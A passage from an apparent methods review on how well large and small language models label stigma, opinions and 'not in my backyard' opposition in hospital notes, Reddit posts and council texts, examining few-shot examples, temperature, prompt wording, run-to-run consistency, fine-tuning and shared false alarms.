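Adding examples narrowed the prevalence gap between models and annotators for some labels and widened it for others. The gap shrank from −20.7 to −7.1 points for factual claims and from +5.7 to +2.8 for "not in my backyard", but grew from +13.1 to +19.5 for opinions and from +4.3 to +6.8 for harmful generalisations. These figures count a text as having a label if at least three of the six models assigned it.

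One possible reason is that models copy how often each label appears in the examples. To test this, the next table compares the share of texts with each label. The few-shot figures for GPT-4.1 and Gemini are calculated from their zero-shot gaps and the gaps pooled over both kinds of prompt.

| Category | Reference labels | The 20 examples | Six-model vote, zero-shot → few-shot | GPT-4.1, zero-shot → few-shot | Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot → few-shot |
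|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or claim | 83% | 75% | 63% → 77% | 77% → 75% | 83% → 82% |
| Own opinion | 53% | 75% | 66% → 73% | 61% → 67% | 59% → 61% |
| Harmful generalisation | 7% | 25% | 11% → 14% | 19% → 15% | 18% → 16% |
| Not in my backyard | 2.5% | 25% | 8% → 5% | 7% → 6% | 8% → 7% |

For facts and opinions, every model's share of labels moves towards the share in the examples, even where this takes it further from the reference. GPT-4.1 and Gemini used the two hostile categories slightly less often, although a quarter of the examples carry each hostile label and matching that share would have meant using them more. For at least these two models, the examples of hostility seem to have had some effect other than indicating how common hostility is.

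The most encouraging result is for "not in my backyard", where the vote's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.35. The scores imply that false alarms fell from about 117 to about 67, while the vote still caught a little over half of the texts that oppose a shelter. However, much of this improvement came from Qwen, a small model whose overcounting roughly halved.

Better examples might have helped more. The prompt defines "not in my backyard" as opposition to local homelessness developments. Yet one of the five examples with that label accuses a woman of collecting pots and pans to sell, a second sneers at the arrival of "another beggar", and neither mentions a development. The team says its annotators agreed on the examples, but only four of the 1,698 texts got all three votes for this label, so at least one of the five probably had the support of only two annotators.

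### What an example can do

Labelled examples can change a model's answer in several ways. Suppose a hospital adds examples to a prompt about stigma towards people who use drugs.

- The examples show the format. After four texts that each end in "yes" or "no", the model is likely to answer the fifth with one word instead of a paragraph.
- They suggest how common each label is. If nine out of ten examples say yes, the model may answer yes more often, whatever the text.
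- They shift the threshold. A very mild remark labelled "yes" can lead the model to flag other mild remarks, even if it is no better at telling which of two remarks is worse.
- They can teach the concept. If "she has been clean for a year" is labelled stigmatising because it implies that drug users are dirty, the model might go on to flag "a dirty urine test".

Only the last of these four brings a model closer to a particular team's idea of stigma. The other three can raise a model's score on one set of texts and lower it on another.

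Researchers change the labels on the examples to test whether models learn from them which texts deserve which label. One method is to shuffle the labels, which preserves the format, the topic and the frequency of each label but breaks the link between each text and its label. When Min and colleagues did this in 2022, mostly on simple tasks, the models did almost as well as with correct labels. In later experiments, shuffled labels hurt performance more as the number of examples grew, so models do use the labels to some extent. Other researchers have flipped the labels, calling positive film reviews negative, or replaced them with meaningless ones such as "A" and "B". A model can only assign these labels correctly by learning from the examples.

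Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, applied the shuffling method to emotions in tweets and Reddit comments, which people often disagree about, as they do about stigma. They first gave each model examples with shuffled labels. Because these examples contained no usable link between text and label, the model's predictions reflected its existing associations, or prior. They then supplied the correct labels. The predictions of the larger models, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, were still closer to their earlier predictions than to the human labels. GPT-3.5 did essentially no better with correct labels than with shuffled ones.

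The models could follow examples that matched their prior. GPT-3.5's score almost doubled when the researchers labelled the examples with its own earlier predictions and scored it against those predictions. The model could therefore produce the right kind of answer, but its answers mostly followed its prior about each emotion. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, put the test text itself among the examples, with its label, so that the model only had to copy the answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 sometimes gave a different label anyway. When the label in the prompt was random, their answers were closer to the human label, which they had not been shown, than to the random one. Smaller models copied more readily, whether the label was right or wrong.

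The researchers propose this as a way to find annotation errors, and it may well reveal some when a model doesn't copy the labels it is given. But the same tendency is a problem for a team with an unusual codebook. If a hospital has decided that "noncompliant" is stigmatising and a model's prior is that the word is neutral, the model may change labels that the annotators chose on purpose.

The same study also provides evidence that examples can convey a subtle distinction. The sentences in one dataset contain slurs that some LGBTQ people have reclaimed, and whether a sentence counts as harmful depends on whether its author belongs to the group. The researchers switched between the labels for group members and those for outsiders without mentioning the author, and the models could infer the intended point of view from the examples. This test was easier than ordinary labelling because the prompt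 again included the answer.

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and findings about emotion may not apply to stigma. Newer models may also be better at following a prompt when it conflicts with associations learned in training. Still, the results suggest a plausible reason why ten examples and a definition changed so little for Baes and colleagues, which is that the model had already been trained on a great deal of text about mental health stigma, and a short prompt may not outweigh that training.

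### How many examples, and which ones

If examples have to overcome a model's prior, more of them should help, and sometimes they do. In Chen and colleagues' study, prompted Llama-3 labelled hospital discharge summaries better with each increase from eight examples to 32. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that using many examples instead of a few improved performance on a wide range of tasks and could override a model's prior.

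*When More Shots Don't Help* (2026) has the most systematic test on social media posts. It covers 756 tweets about the HPV vaccine, labelled as in favour of it, against it, or neutral or unclear. Seven models labelled half the tweets after being shown 0 to 30 examples from the other half, in steps of three. The researchers also compared a basic prompt with a detailed one that defined each label, listed the kinds of statement to consider and warned about the consequences of mistakes.

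GPT-4 Turbo had the best macro-F1 over the three labels, 0.90, with six examples and the detailed prompt. Its score generally declined as the researchers added more examples, except when they divided the examples equally among the labels. The smaller GPT-4o mini did best with no examples. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, scored only 0.64 with the detailed prompt and no examples, but three examples raised its score by about 0.20. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did best with 27 examples.

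The differences are too irregular to recommend any one number of examples, and some are probably noise, because only about 31 test tweets, those that are neutral or unclear, determine a third of the macro-F1. The tweets are also easier than most stigma data, because the researchers dropped the 28% of the original sample on which their three annotators disagreed.

How the examples were chosen mattered more consistently, especially for the smaller models. Picking an equal number from each label usually worked better than picking at random, probably because only 8% of the tweets are neutral or unclear, so a random set of six would contain none about 60% of the time. Stigma is often rarer than that. If 1% of a hospital's notes are stigmatising, ten random examples would contain no stigma about 90% of the time.

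Baes and colleagues, by contrast, gave the models ten stigmatising sentences and no harmless ones. Compared with the bare question, this led Gemini and DeepSeek to flag more but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 to flag less, although one might expect such examples to make every model flag more. None of the four models saw a near miss, such as a journalist quoting a prejudice in order to criticise it. The team could have included some stigma-free sentences, since it had written many for its collection of examples. When it compared one example with ten for the finer categories, only GPT-5.5 consistently did better with ten, which often confused the other models.

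Majority-vote labels may also make weaker examples than one person's labels. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tested how well six models predicted the labels of a single annotator or a majority vote after seeing 45 examples labelled by the same source. On emotions and moral judgements, the models usually reproduced the majority's labels less well than those of most individual annotators. The researchers favour the explanation that the majority is made up of different people on different texts, so the examples contradict each other. Their evidence is correlational, and they conclude that voting explains only part of the models' difficulty.

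A city could avoid these contradictions by choosing only examples that annotators labeled unanimously, or by having one trained person label all of them. But unanimous texts are usually easy ones that show little about where the boundary lies, and a single annotator's labels show only where that person draws it. The best compromise would probably be examples that the whole team has discussed, including at least one pair of similar texts with different labels, though none of these studies tested that.

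### Asking the model to reason first

Many prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning before giving a label, in the hope that it will apply the definition step by step. This helped a little on the discharge summaries, but less than listing the signs of stigmatising language and naming the suspect word.

The evidence is less favourable for more subjective labels. The study of majority votes found that adding written reasons to the examples did not improve results on emotions or moral judgements. The comparison is not quite fair, since those prompts had room for only 15 examples instead of 45. The order of a prompt also matters. Karr and colleagues ask for the explanation after the labels, so it cannot affect them.

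The stigma experiment of May 2026 doesn't settle this either. GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek all used their built-in reasoning, while the team switched it off for Sonnet. Sonnet's recall fell 18 points when it was given the rule, and GPT-5.5's fell 5. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason applies a rule too rigidly, but the two models differ in many other ways. Running Sonnet again with reasoning switched on would be an easy way to test this.

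### An experiment that would settle the matter

It is unclear whether instructions teach a model the annotators' idea of stigma or mostly change its threshold for applying the label. Researchers could test this with two codebooks that differ only in whether they count a person's report of having been stigmatised, such as "The landlord stopped answering once I mentioned rehab". Trained annotators would label the same texts under both codebooks, and each model would do the same with the exact wording of each codebook in its prompt.

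A model that follows the rule should change its answers only on the reports, while one that has just become more cautious would flag fewer texts of every kind. As a check, some prompts should replace the rule with a sentence that carries no information about stigma, such as "Answer yes only if you are sure." If that sentence works as well as the rule, there is no evidence that the rule's content helped.

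The models should also rate each text from 0 to 100 instead of only answering yes or no. Researchers could then compare two prompts at the same number of flags, say the 87 texts with the highest ratings. A prompt that teaches the model the concept would move stigmatising texts up the list, while one that only shifts the threshold would leave the order unchanged, so the top 87 would contain no more stigmatising texts than before.

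To tell whether the definition, the examples or the decision rule brings a model closer to annotators, a study would need to test all eight combinations of the three. Baes and colleagues tested five. Each version with examples should be run with several different sets, some of them with shuffled labels. If correct labels do no better than shuffled ones, the examples are only showing the model the format, the topic or how often each label occurs.

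The test should use many more texts, chosen without help from any of the tested models. With 87 stigmatising texts, the F1 scores had a margin of error of about ±0.08. Reducing that to ±0.03 would take roughly 600 stigmatising texts, which is a lot to annotate, but the work would only need to be done once. Researchers could then run the same prompts on each new model to see whether newer models follow a codebook more closely or just start from a prior that happens to be nearer to it.

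## Whether small open-weight models label consistently

Comparing two prompts only makes sense if the model labels the texts the same way each time it is given the same prompt. Small open-weight models don't always do so, yet hospitals and cities have good reasons to want them. A hospital can run one without sending patients' notes to another company. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, labelled 3,643 hospital notes offline on one desktop PC. An organisation also pays no fee per text and can keep the same model file for years, whereas the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends considering local models for projects that need reproducible results or strict control of their data.

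But even if the file never changes, the labels can be inconsistent in four ways:

- The model gives a text a different label when someone runs the same prompt again.
- A small change to the prompt's wording changes many labels.
- The model does reasonably well on one category and very badly on another.
- The reply doesn't contain a readable label.

### Running the same prompt again

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely words. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely word.

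In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran seven open-weight models ten times each at a temperature of 1. The models answered yes-or-no questions about political texts, such as whether a passage was about gun control. Three doctoral students labelled the same texts. The table shows the share of texts that got both a yes and a no from the same model.

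| Model (parameters) | Texts on which the students agreed | Texts on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 12% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 13% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 11% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 1% | 2% |

This measure is demanding because even if a model has a 95% chance of labeling a text yes, ten runs will include at least one no about 40% of the time. But the differences between models are large, and size doesn't explain them. The least consistent model on the disputed texts has 20 billion parameters, and one of the most consistent has 7 billion.

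Llama, GPT-OSS and the larger Qwen changed their labels between runs more often on texts that people disagreed about. A team using one of these models could therefore run it several times and send the texts with changing labels to a person. That wouldn't work with the smaller Qwen, whose labels were just as stable on disputed texts as on clear ones.

### What temperature did to hospital notes

Xavier and colleagues tested how temperature affects stigma labelling, using Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each model labelled all the notes with only an instruction, and again with six labelled notes in the prompt, three of them stigmatising. Annotators had marked 49% of the notes as stigmatising. The shares of flagged notes below are calculated from the published counts.

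| Model and prompt | Notes flagged at 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 | Accuracy at 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, no examples | 1% / 2% / 2% | 51.9% / 52.2% / 52.5% |
| 8B, no examples | 8% / 10% / 10% | 57.6% / 58.6% / 58.7% |
| 3B, six examples | 17% / 21% / 23% | 62.3% / 64.2% / 65.1% |
| 8B, six examples | 73% / 72% / 71% | 70.2% / 70.2% / 68.9% |

Temperature changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. Examples mattered far more, raising the share of notes the 8B model flagged from 8% to 73% at the lowest temperature. With examples, it found 94.1% of the stigmatising notes but cleared only 47.4% of the harmless ones. If 1% of a hospital's notes were stigmatising, about 98% of this model's flags would be false alarms. Without examples, the 3B model at the lowest temperature cleared 99.7% of the harmless notes but found only 2% of the stigmatising ones, so its accuracy was barely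 above the 51% it would have got by always answering no.

The study concludes that smaller models do better at higher temperatures because added "creativity" makes up for their weaker grasp of context. A simpler explanation is that raising the temperature moves the answers closer to an even split. Suppose a model assigns "stigmatising" a 30% probability at a temperature of 1, or odds of 3 to 7. At a temperature of *T*, the odds become (3/7) to the power 1/*T*, so the model outputs "stigmatising" 24% of the time at 0.75 but only 3% of the time at 0.25.

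In all four rows, the share of flagged notes moved towards 50% as the temperature rose. About half the notes in this set are stigmatising, so the shift helped the models that flagged too few. It slightly hurt the one that flagged too many. In an ordinary hospital, where stigma is rare, raising the temperature would probably add mostly false alarms.

Xavier and colleagues ran each setting only once, so their experiment can't show how often a label would change if the same prompt were repeated at the same temperature. They list this as a limitation. Each prompt also included the three previous notes of each kind as examples, so the examples changed from note to note, and some of the model's inconsistency may come from these changes in the prompt.

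### Replies without a usable label

In their HIV study, Chen and colleagues told the models to answer only "yes" or "no". Without examples in the prompt, two of the three prompted models often failed to do so. The worst case was 12 of the 38 test sentences (32%) for one type of stigma. Adding one example to the prompt eliminated the problem.

The published scores leave out unusable answers, which makes the models that gave them look better than they are. The third column below shows these scores recalculated with each unusable answer counted as a no.

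| Model | Unusable answers without examples, of 152 | Micro-F1 without examples, published → recalculated | Micro-F1 with one example | Micro-F1 with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 40 | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| MedGemma (27B) | 44 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 0 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Five examples improved the score of MedGemma, Google's medical model, by about six points because it then answered every question, although the published figures show no gain. With a single example, its answers were readable, but it found only 18 of the 46 positives. It had found 27 with no examples, despite leaving 12 of the 46 unanswered. Because readable answers are easy to mistake for correct ones, a team should report separately how many answers are readable and how many are correct.

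High temperatures can also make replies unreadable, including those from large models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, which did slightly better at a temperature of 1 than at 0. At 1.5, both runs failed completely, largely because the model stopped producing the required data format.

### Changing the wording

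Karr and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and looked at how much the model overcounted "not in my backyard", which annotators found in 2.5% of the texts.

| Prompt | Texts Qwen labelled | Prevalence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | +37.6 points |
| Categories in a different order | 12.7% | +10.2 points |
| Without the opening line that calls the model an expert | 42.4% | +39.9 points |

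Shuffling the categories may not explain why most of the error disappeared, because the original prompt was run under different conditions. Its figure comes from stored answers in which Qwen handled all 16 categories in one reply. For the other two versions, the team ran Qwen again, asked about one category at a time, and used a compressed copy of the model that stores each weight in 4 bits. Any of these differences could have changed the answers. The team did not run the original wording under the new conditions, which would have given a fairer comparison.

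The two new runs differ only in the order of the categories and the opening line. Neither change adds information about homelessness, yet one run labelled more than three times as many texts as the other. Even the lower count, about 216 texts, is too high. Only 42 texts truly oppose a shelter, so at least 174 of those labels must be wrong.

Nakamura and colleagues tested wording more systematically, building 64 prompts for each task by including or leaving out six components, such as a definition, classification rules and a role for the model. On the tasks where people agreed best, the smaller Qwen gave different labels under two randomly chosen prompts for 5% of the clear texts and 16% of the disputed ones, even though it almost never changed its answer between runs. Mistral's labels differed for 19% of the clear texts. Classification rules improved agreement with people the most, by about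 three percentage points, and a role improved it by about one.

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3 on matching English and Chinese versions of a stigma detection task based on Meng and colleagues' interviews. Both models missed more stigma with the Chinese prompts, but their precision hardly changed. A hospital that translates a tested prompt therefore needs to test the translation too.

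### Good at one category, bad at another

The homelessness study shows how uneven small models can be across categories. With five examples in the prompt, average macro-F1 rose from 16 to 23 for both Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini and from 28 to 32 for Qwen, still well below the 43 and 44 of GPT-4.1 and Gemini. (The January 2026 versions of the paper gave the same figures for the three small models under the heading "fine-tuned", so readers of those versions may credit training with an improvement that came from examples.)

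Some strange patterns don't show up in the averages. The next table gives the share of texts that each model assigned to four categories when prompted without examples, calculated from the published gaps.

| Category | Annotators | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or claim | 83% | 28% | 10% | 55% | 77% |
| Own opinion | 53% | 66% | 31% | 83% | 61% |
| Harmful generalisation | 7% | 16% | 5% | 44% | 19% |
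| Not in my backyard | 2.5% | 18% | 19% | 40% | 7% |

Phi-4 Mini flagged nearly twice as many texts for opposing a local shelter as for containing a factual claim. Blank or garbled replies alone can't explain this, because they would have lowered both counts. The team used a temperature of 0.1, so random variation in a single run is also an unlikely cause.

With examples in the prompt, Qwen still overcounted "not in my backyard" by about 17 points and Llama by about 16. Adding examples raised Llama's macro-F1 but lowered its micro-F1 from 39 to 37.

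Averaging the gaps understates Llama's error because its severe undercount of facts cancels its overcounts in other categories. Over 15 categories, its average gap is only +3.4 points, compared with +9.9 for GPT-4.1. If the signs are ignored, the average error is 13.6 points for Llama and 10.9 for GPT-4.1. Qwen has the highest macro-F1 of the three small models but also the largest average error, 18.1 points, so the small model that is best at finding texts may also give the least accurate counts.

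### What fixed settings and forced answers can fix

Setting the temperature to 0 is an easy fix for labels that change between runs. To get identical results later, a team also needs to save the prompt, the software and any compressed copy of the model. But a fixed setting can also make the model repeat the same mistake on every run. The 3B Llama flagged the fewest notes at the lowest temperature tested, and it would probably have missed even more at 0.

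Software can prevent unreadable replies by blocking every word except the permitted labels. Xavier and colleagues used a weaker constraint, limiting each reply to one token. Their tables count every note as right or wrong, so they don't show how often that token was something other than the two permitted letters. Forcing an answer also means a team can't use unreadable replies to notice that something went wrong. A one-token limit also keeps models from reasoning before they answer, so Xavier and colleagues removed it when they tested a reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. That model reached about 60% accuracy at best on 300 notes.

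### Taking a vote

A majority vote over repeated runs can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, so it only helps if the runs differ. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a model decided whether pairs of shop listings described the same product. Its answers agreed 99.7% of the time over five runs at a temperature of 0.7. Voting raised F1 from 0.969 to 0.974 at five times the cost. A less stable model on a harder task might gain more.

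Different models make more varied mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues found that a majority vote among 13 models, including closed ones, raised agreement with individual people (Krippendorff's alpha) by an average of 0.07. On the homelessness texts, a vote among Karr and colleagues' six models did less well. These counts for "not in my backyard" are calculated from the published scores for prompts without examples. That part of the study uses a slightly larger set of 1,708 texts, 46 of which oppose a shelter.

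| Models that must say yes | Texts flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 404 | 35 |
| Three | 144 | 27 |
| Five | 14 | 7 |
| Six | 2 | 2 |

The paper presents the first row as the result for "any model", with a gap of +21.0 points. That can't be right, because Qwen alone labels 40% of the texts. The paper's count of false alarms implies a gap of about +57 points when one vote is enough. A rounding error probably raised the one-vote threshold to two and the four-vote threshold to five, since the published results for one and two votes are identical, as are those for four and five.

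Karr and colleagues present the stricter vote as a way to reduce the gap, and it does, from +5.7 to −1.9 points. But it misses 39 of the 46 texts, so a city using it would get a more accurate total without finding most of the posts it wanted to read.

### Training on a larger model's labels

Karr and colleagues also fine-tuned the three small models on GPT-4.1's labels for the 48,389 texts that people hadn't labelled. Averaged over the four sources, macro-F1 rose from 16 to 24 for Llama and from 16 to 23 for Phi-4 Mini, but fell from 28 to 27 for Qwen. Including five examples in the prompt had worked about as well for Llama and Phi-4 Mini, and clearly better for Qwen. Fine-tuning raised micro-F1 for all three models, to between 50 and 58, so it mostly helped with common categories.

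Most of the improvement was on Reddit.

| Source | Llama 3.2, before → after | Phi-4 Mini, before → after | Qwen2.5, before → after | GPT-4.1, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 19 → 44 | 15 → 34 | 36 → 50 | 51 |
| X | 17 → 21 | 12 → 21 | 28 → 20 | 43 |
| News | 15 → 16 | 17 → 16 | 23 → 15 | 35 |
| Council meetings | 14 → 15 | 18 → 20 | 27 → 22 | 38 |

Reddit comments make up 69% of the corpus, which probably explains the pattern. On Reddit, Qwen came within a point of its teacher model, which is very good for a model that can run on an ordinary computer. A city that mainly wanted to follow Reddit could seriously consider this approach, while one interested in council meetings would do better with examples.

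Some of these figures need checking, though. The trained Llama and Phi-4 Mini have the same macro-F1 and the same micro-F1, to two decimals, on both news and X. That could be a copying error, or both models may have learned to give nearly every text the same few labels. The paper does say that training may have stopped too early.

A small model trained this way also learns the mistakes of its teacher, GPT-4.1. On the Reddit texts that people had labelled, GPT-4.1 found "not in my backyard" in 10.4%, twice the annotators' 5.2%, and a perfect copy would do the same. After training, the small models' gaps in this category were between −1.9 and +3.0 points, but the team had used some of the human labels to choose how confident a model must be before it assigns a category. Qwen's gap of −1.9 points is large relative to the reference share of about 2.5%. It flagged only about 0.6% of the texts,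 so it must have missed roughly three quarters of the real cases.

The same labels were more useful for training ModernBERT, a classifier with only 150 million parameters. Its macro-F1 was 25 when trained on human labels alone and 35 when trained on GPT-4.1's, higher than any of the small language models scored. The paper concludes that the quantity of data matters more than model size. But two similar classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, scored no higher than 20 with the same data, so quantity alone isn't enough.

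Trained models are inconsistent in a different way, because training involves chance. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh trained their stuttering classifier 20 times with different random starting points. Its macro-F1 for detecting whether stigma was present stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, but the best confidence cut-off ranged from 0.05 to 0.78, so a team that retrains its model has to choose the cut-off again.

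### Size, age or following instructions

*SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on invented group chats and messages to an assistant, covering 93 kinds of stigma. Each model ran once, at temperature 0 where possible. The table gives their accuracy at deciding whether stigma was present.

| Model (parameters) | Single messages | Group chats |
|---|---|---|
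| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 89% | 98% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 85% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 74% | 83% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | 73% | 69% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 66% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion) | 62% | 90% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 55% | 59% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 49% | 37% |

The two smallest models came last, so size seems to matter at the bottom of the range. Among the rest, larger models did not consistently do better, and Mistral Small beat models three to five times its size. A model's age predicts its rank even less well than its size does. Qwen3 is about a year newer than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and did worse, while Mistral Small, from January 2025, beat the newer Nemotron in both settings. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the texts to fit assigned labels, and the scores measure agreement with those labels, so a model's rank could be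 different on real posts labelled by people.

Training can matter more than size. Karr and colleagues ran the OATH-Frames classifier, which has fewer than a billion parameters, on their texts. Its macro-F1 over its nine categories was 42.1, the same as GPT-4.1's when prompted with examples, while Qwen's was 31.7.

Difficulty following instructions is consistent with several of the other results. MedGemma, at 27 billion parameters, often failed to answer yes or no, while the smaller GPT-OSS always did. Nakamura and colleagues' more reliable tasks asked one yes-or-no question at a time, and on these every model except Mistral agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or somewhat less. When the researchers rewrote one codebook with clearer, more detailed rules, agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 and most recent models improved too, but the 7-billion-parameter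 Mistral and Qwen2.5 got worse. Long instructions may be too hard for them to follow. If so, following the advice to put the whole codebook in the prompt could make small models perform worse.

Other evidence doesn't fit so well. Qwen still labelled 42% of the homelessness texts as "not in my backyard" in one of the single-category runs, so handling 16 categories at once can't be its only problem. Fong and colleagues found that adding definitions changed most scores only modestly, although accuracy on speakers' roles rose by 6 points for single messages and fell by 10 for group chats. The models in these comparisons differ in too many ways to separate the causes. A better test would use several sizes of one model family and give each a short and a long version of the same codebook, first with one category per question and then with all categories together.

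## Which texts models and annotators label differently

Several models often made the same mistake on the same homelessness text, more often than if their mistakes were independent. Without examples in the prompt, 117 texts were labelled "not in my backyard" by at least three of Karr and colleagues' six models, against the annotators' majority. Judging by how often each model overcounted this category, independent mistakes would have produced only about 60 such texts. The mental health texts also suggest that models share mistakes, since a minority of even the easy texts were mislabelled by most combinations of model and prompt.

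Researchers picked the published examples of these errors by hand, so the examples illustrate the patterns but don't show how common each one is.

### Illness and risk mistaken for prejudice

In the test set by Baes and colleagues, models flagged as stigmatizing a Reddit user's question about how long cannabis stays in the body and whether it could lead to schizophrenia. The question treats schizophrenia as something to avoid but doesn't judge people who have it. Models also flagged a news story that linked a rise in classroom outbursts to a national mental health crisis, although the story explained the outbursts as a sign that children needed help. Baes and colleagues suspect that the models reacted to phrases like "lashing out".

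Hospital notes produce similar false alarms. When Xavier and colleagues reviewed some of the disagreements, they found that models had mistaken neutral descriptions of fractures, controlled diabetes and complications after surgery for judgements of the patient. They also say that long emergency department notes about risk were especially prone to this, but their counts don't support that. Across all 12 settings, the models wrongly flagged 15.8% of harmless emergency notes and 15.7% of all harmless notes.

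Another Reddit post from the mental health set is less clearly a false alarm. It says that people with borderline personality disorder lash out when they feel cornered and can use what they know about their loved ones against them. The annotators' final label was "no stigma", though Baes and colleagues describe it as a difficult case. Under the annotators' rule, attributing a negative trait to people with a condition counts as stigma, and the post comes very close to that. A model's decision to flag it may therefore reflect a slightly different threshold for stigma rather than a misreading of the post.

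### Mentioning a prejudice without sharing it

Some texts contain a stigmatising word or idea that the writer doesn't endorse. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a hospital note saying that a patient feels "stinking drunk". They labelled the note harmless because the words were the patient's own.

Five of the six models made a clearer mistake on one of the homelessness texts. A Reddit user complained that everybody wants affordable housing but nobody will give up their two-car garage, backyard and white picket fence. These five labelled this "not in my backyard", although the writer was criticising people who won't make room for housing. A model could make this mistake by looking for the topic of local opposition rather than the writer's own position. This sort of mistake is particularly bad for a city, which would then count supporters of new housing as opponents.

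### The 117 shared false alarms

Karr and colleagues searched the 117 texts for words and punctuation that might have misled the models. They compared these texts with 672 that neither the majority of annotators nor any model had labelled "not in my backyard", and with the 42 that do oppose a shelter or similar development.

| Feature | Shared false alarms | Texts no model flagged | Real opposition |
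|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | 32.5% | 9.7% | 31.0% |
| Housing or homelessness words | 89.7% | 72.2% | 92.9% |
| Opposition verbs | 8.5% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| Words about nearness or the local area | 9.4% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| "Affordable housing" or similar | 11.1% | 16.8% | 11.9% |

The researchers conclude that models take housing words and questions as signs of opposition. That may be right, but the researchers acknowledge that these figures show only a correlation.

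The main difficulty is that question marks and housing words are about as common in real opposition (last column) as in the false alarms. Any model that was fairly good at finding texts that resemble opposition would therefore produce false alarms with these features, whatever it was responding to. Housing words alone also can't trigger the label, since about 485 of the texts that no model flagged contain them. The low figure for opposition verbs is weak evidence, because only 7 of the 42 texts with real opposition contain one.

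The source of the texts could also explain part of the pattern. Of the 42 opposing texts, 30 came from Reddit and none from news. If people on Reddit ask more questions and also argue more about shelters, question marks would be more common among the false alarms even if punctuation had no effect on the models' labels.

The team also edited the 117 texts, for example by deleting the housing words, and measured what changed. They scored the edited texts with a separate, much simpler classifier that they had trained to recognise the false alarms from the words in the text. Giving the edited texts to the six models instead would have been a good test.

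Deleting housing words lowered that classifier's score for 74% of the 105 texts that had any. Deleting question marks changed no scores, probably because classifiers of this kind usually ignore punctuation. Adding a statement of opposition lowered the score for 62% of the texts, which makes sense if the score measures resemblance to a false alarm but would be very strange if it measured how likely a language model is to detect opposition. The edits confirm that housing words are typical of the 117 texts, but it is still unknown whether any of the six models would have changed its answer on the edited texts.

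### Stigma that models miss

Baes and colleagues describe cases of stigma that the models missed, and in most of them the writer is not openly hostile. In one hopeful post, a person with alcoholism looks forward to returning to a place they had avoided out of shame. The annotators labelled the post as self-stigma because of the shame.

In another post, a teenager describes a very strict home, with rules about grades, chores and screen time. Near the end, the teenager mentions that their stepfather dismisses their ADHD diagnosis and that their mother says they use it as "an excuse". The stigma is plain, but it takes up one sentence of a long post mainly about something else.

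The third example is more debatable. Two autistic adults who depend on daily support at home write that they fear disabled people will be overlooked again when the government hands out pandemic relief. The annotators labeled this as structural stigma. Many readers would see it as a request for funding, and a model could reasonably treat it as one.

Models also miss labels unrelated to hostility. At a council meeting, someone said, "Those people are not throw away people just because they are homeless." Karr and colleagues' annotators marked this as a factual claim, but five of the six models didn't. When at least three of the six models had to agree on the label, they undercounted claims by 33 points in council meetings and 40 points on X, but by only 5 or 6 points in news and on Reddit.

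This is partly because the annotators interpreted "claim" very broadly. Two of the three even counted a speaker's view that a bathhouse would be useful for the city to build. The annotators also found council speech difficult, and agreed with the majority label on claims less often there than on any other source. GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the annotators' total across all four sources, so most of the shortfall came from the other four models.

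### Hostile wording is a poor guide

Existing filters are unlikely to catch the stigma that language models miss. Baes and colleagues ran four older classifiers on their 470 texts, which scored toxicity, hate speech, general sentiment, and sentiment towards the condition named in the text. The hate speech score and the two sentiment scores had no statistically significant association with the annotators' stigma labels. Toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.064 with stigma, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

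They also report an AUC of 0.60 for toxicity, which means that a randomly chosen text with stigma has a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen text without it 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 87 stigmatising texts and 383 others, chance alone would rarely produce an AUC that high, so toxicity is probably linked to stigma, but far too weakly to use as a filter. The link might be stronger in ordinary posts, because the team deliberately added texts that were hard to classify.

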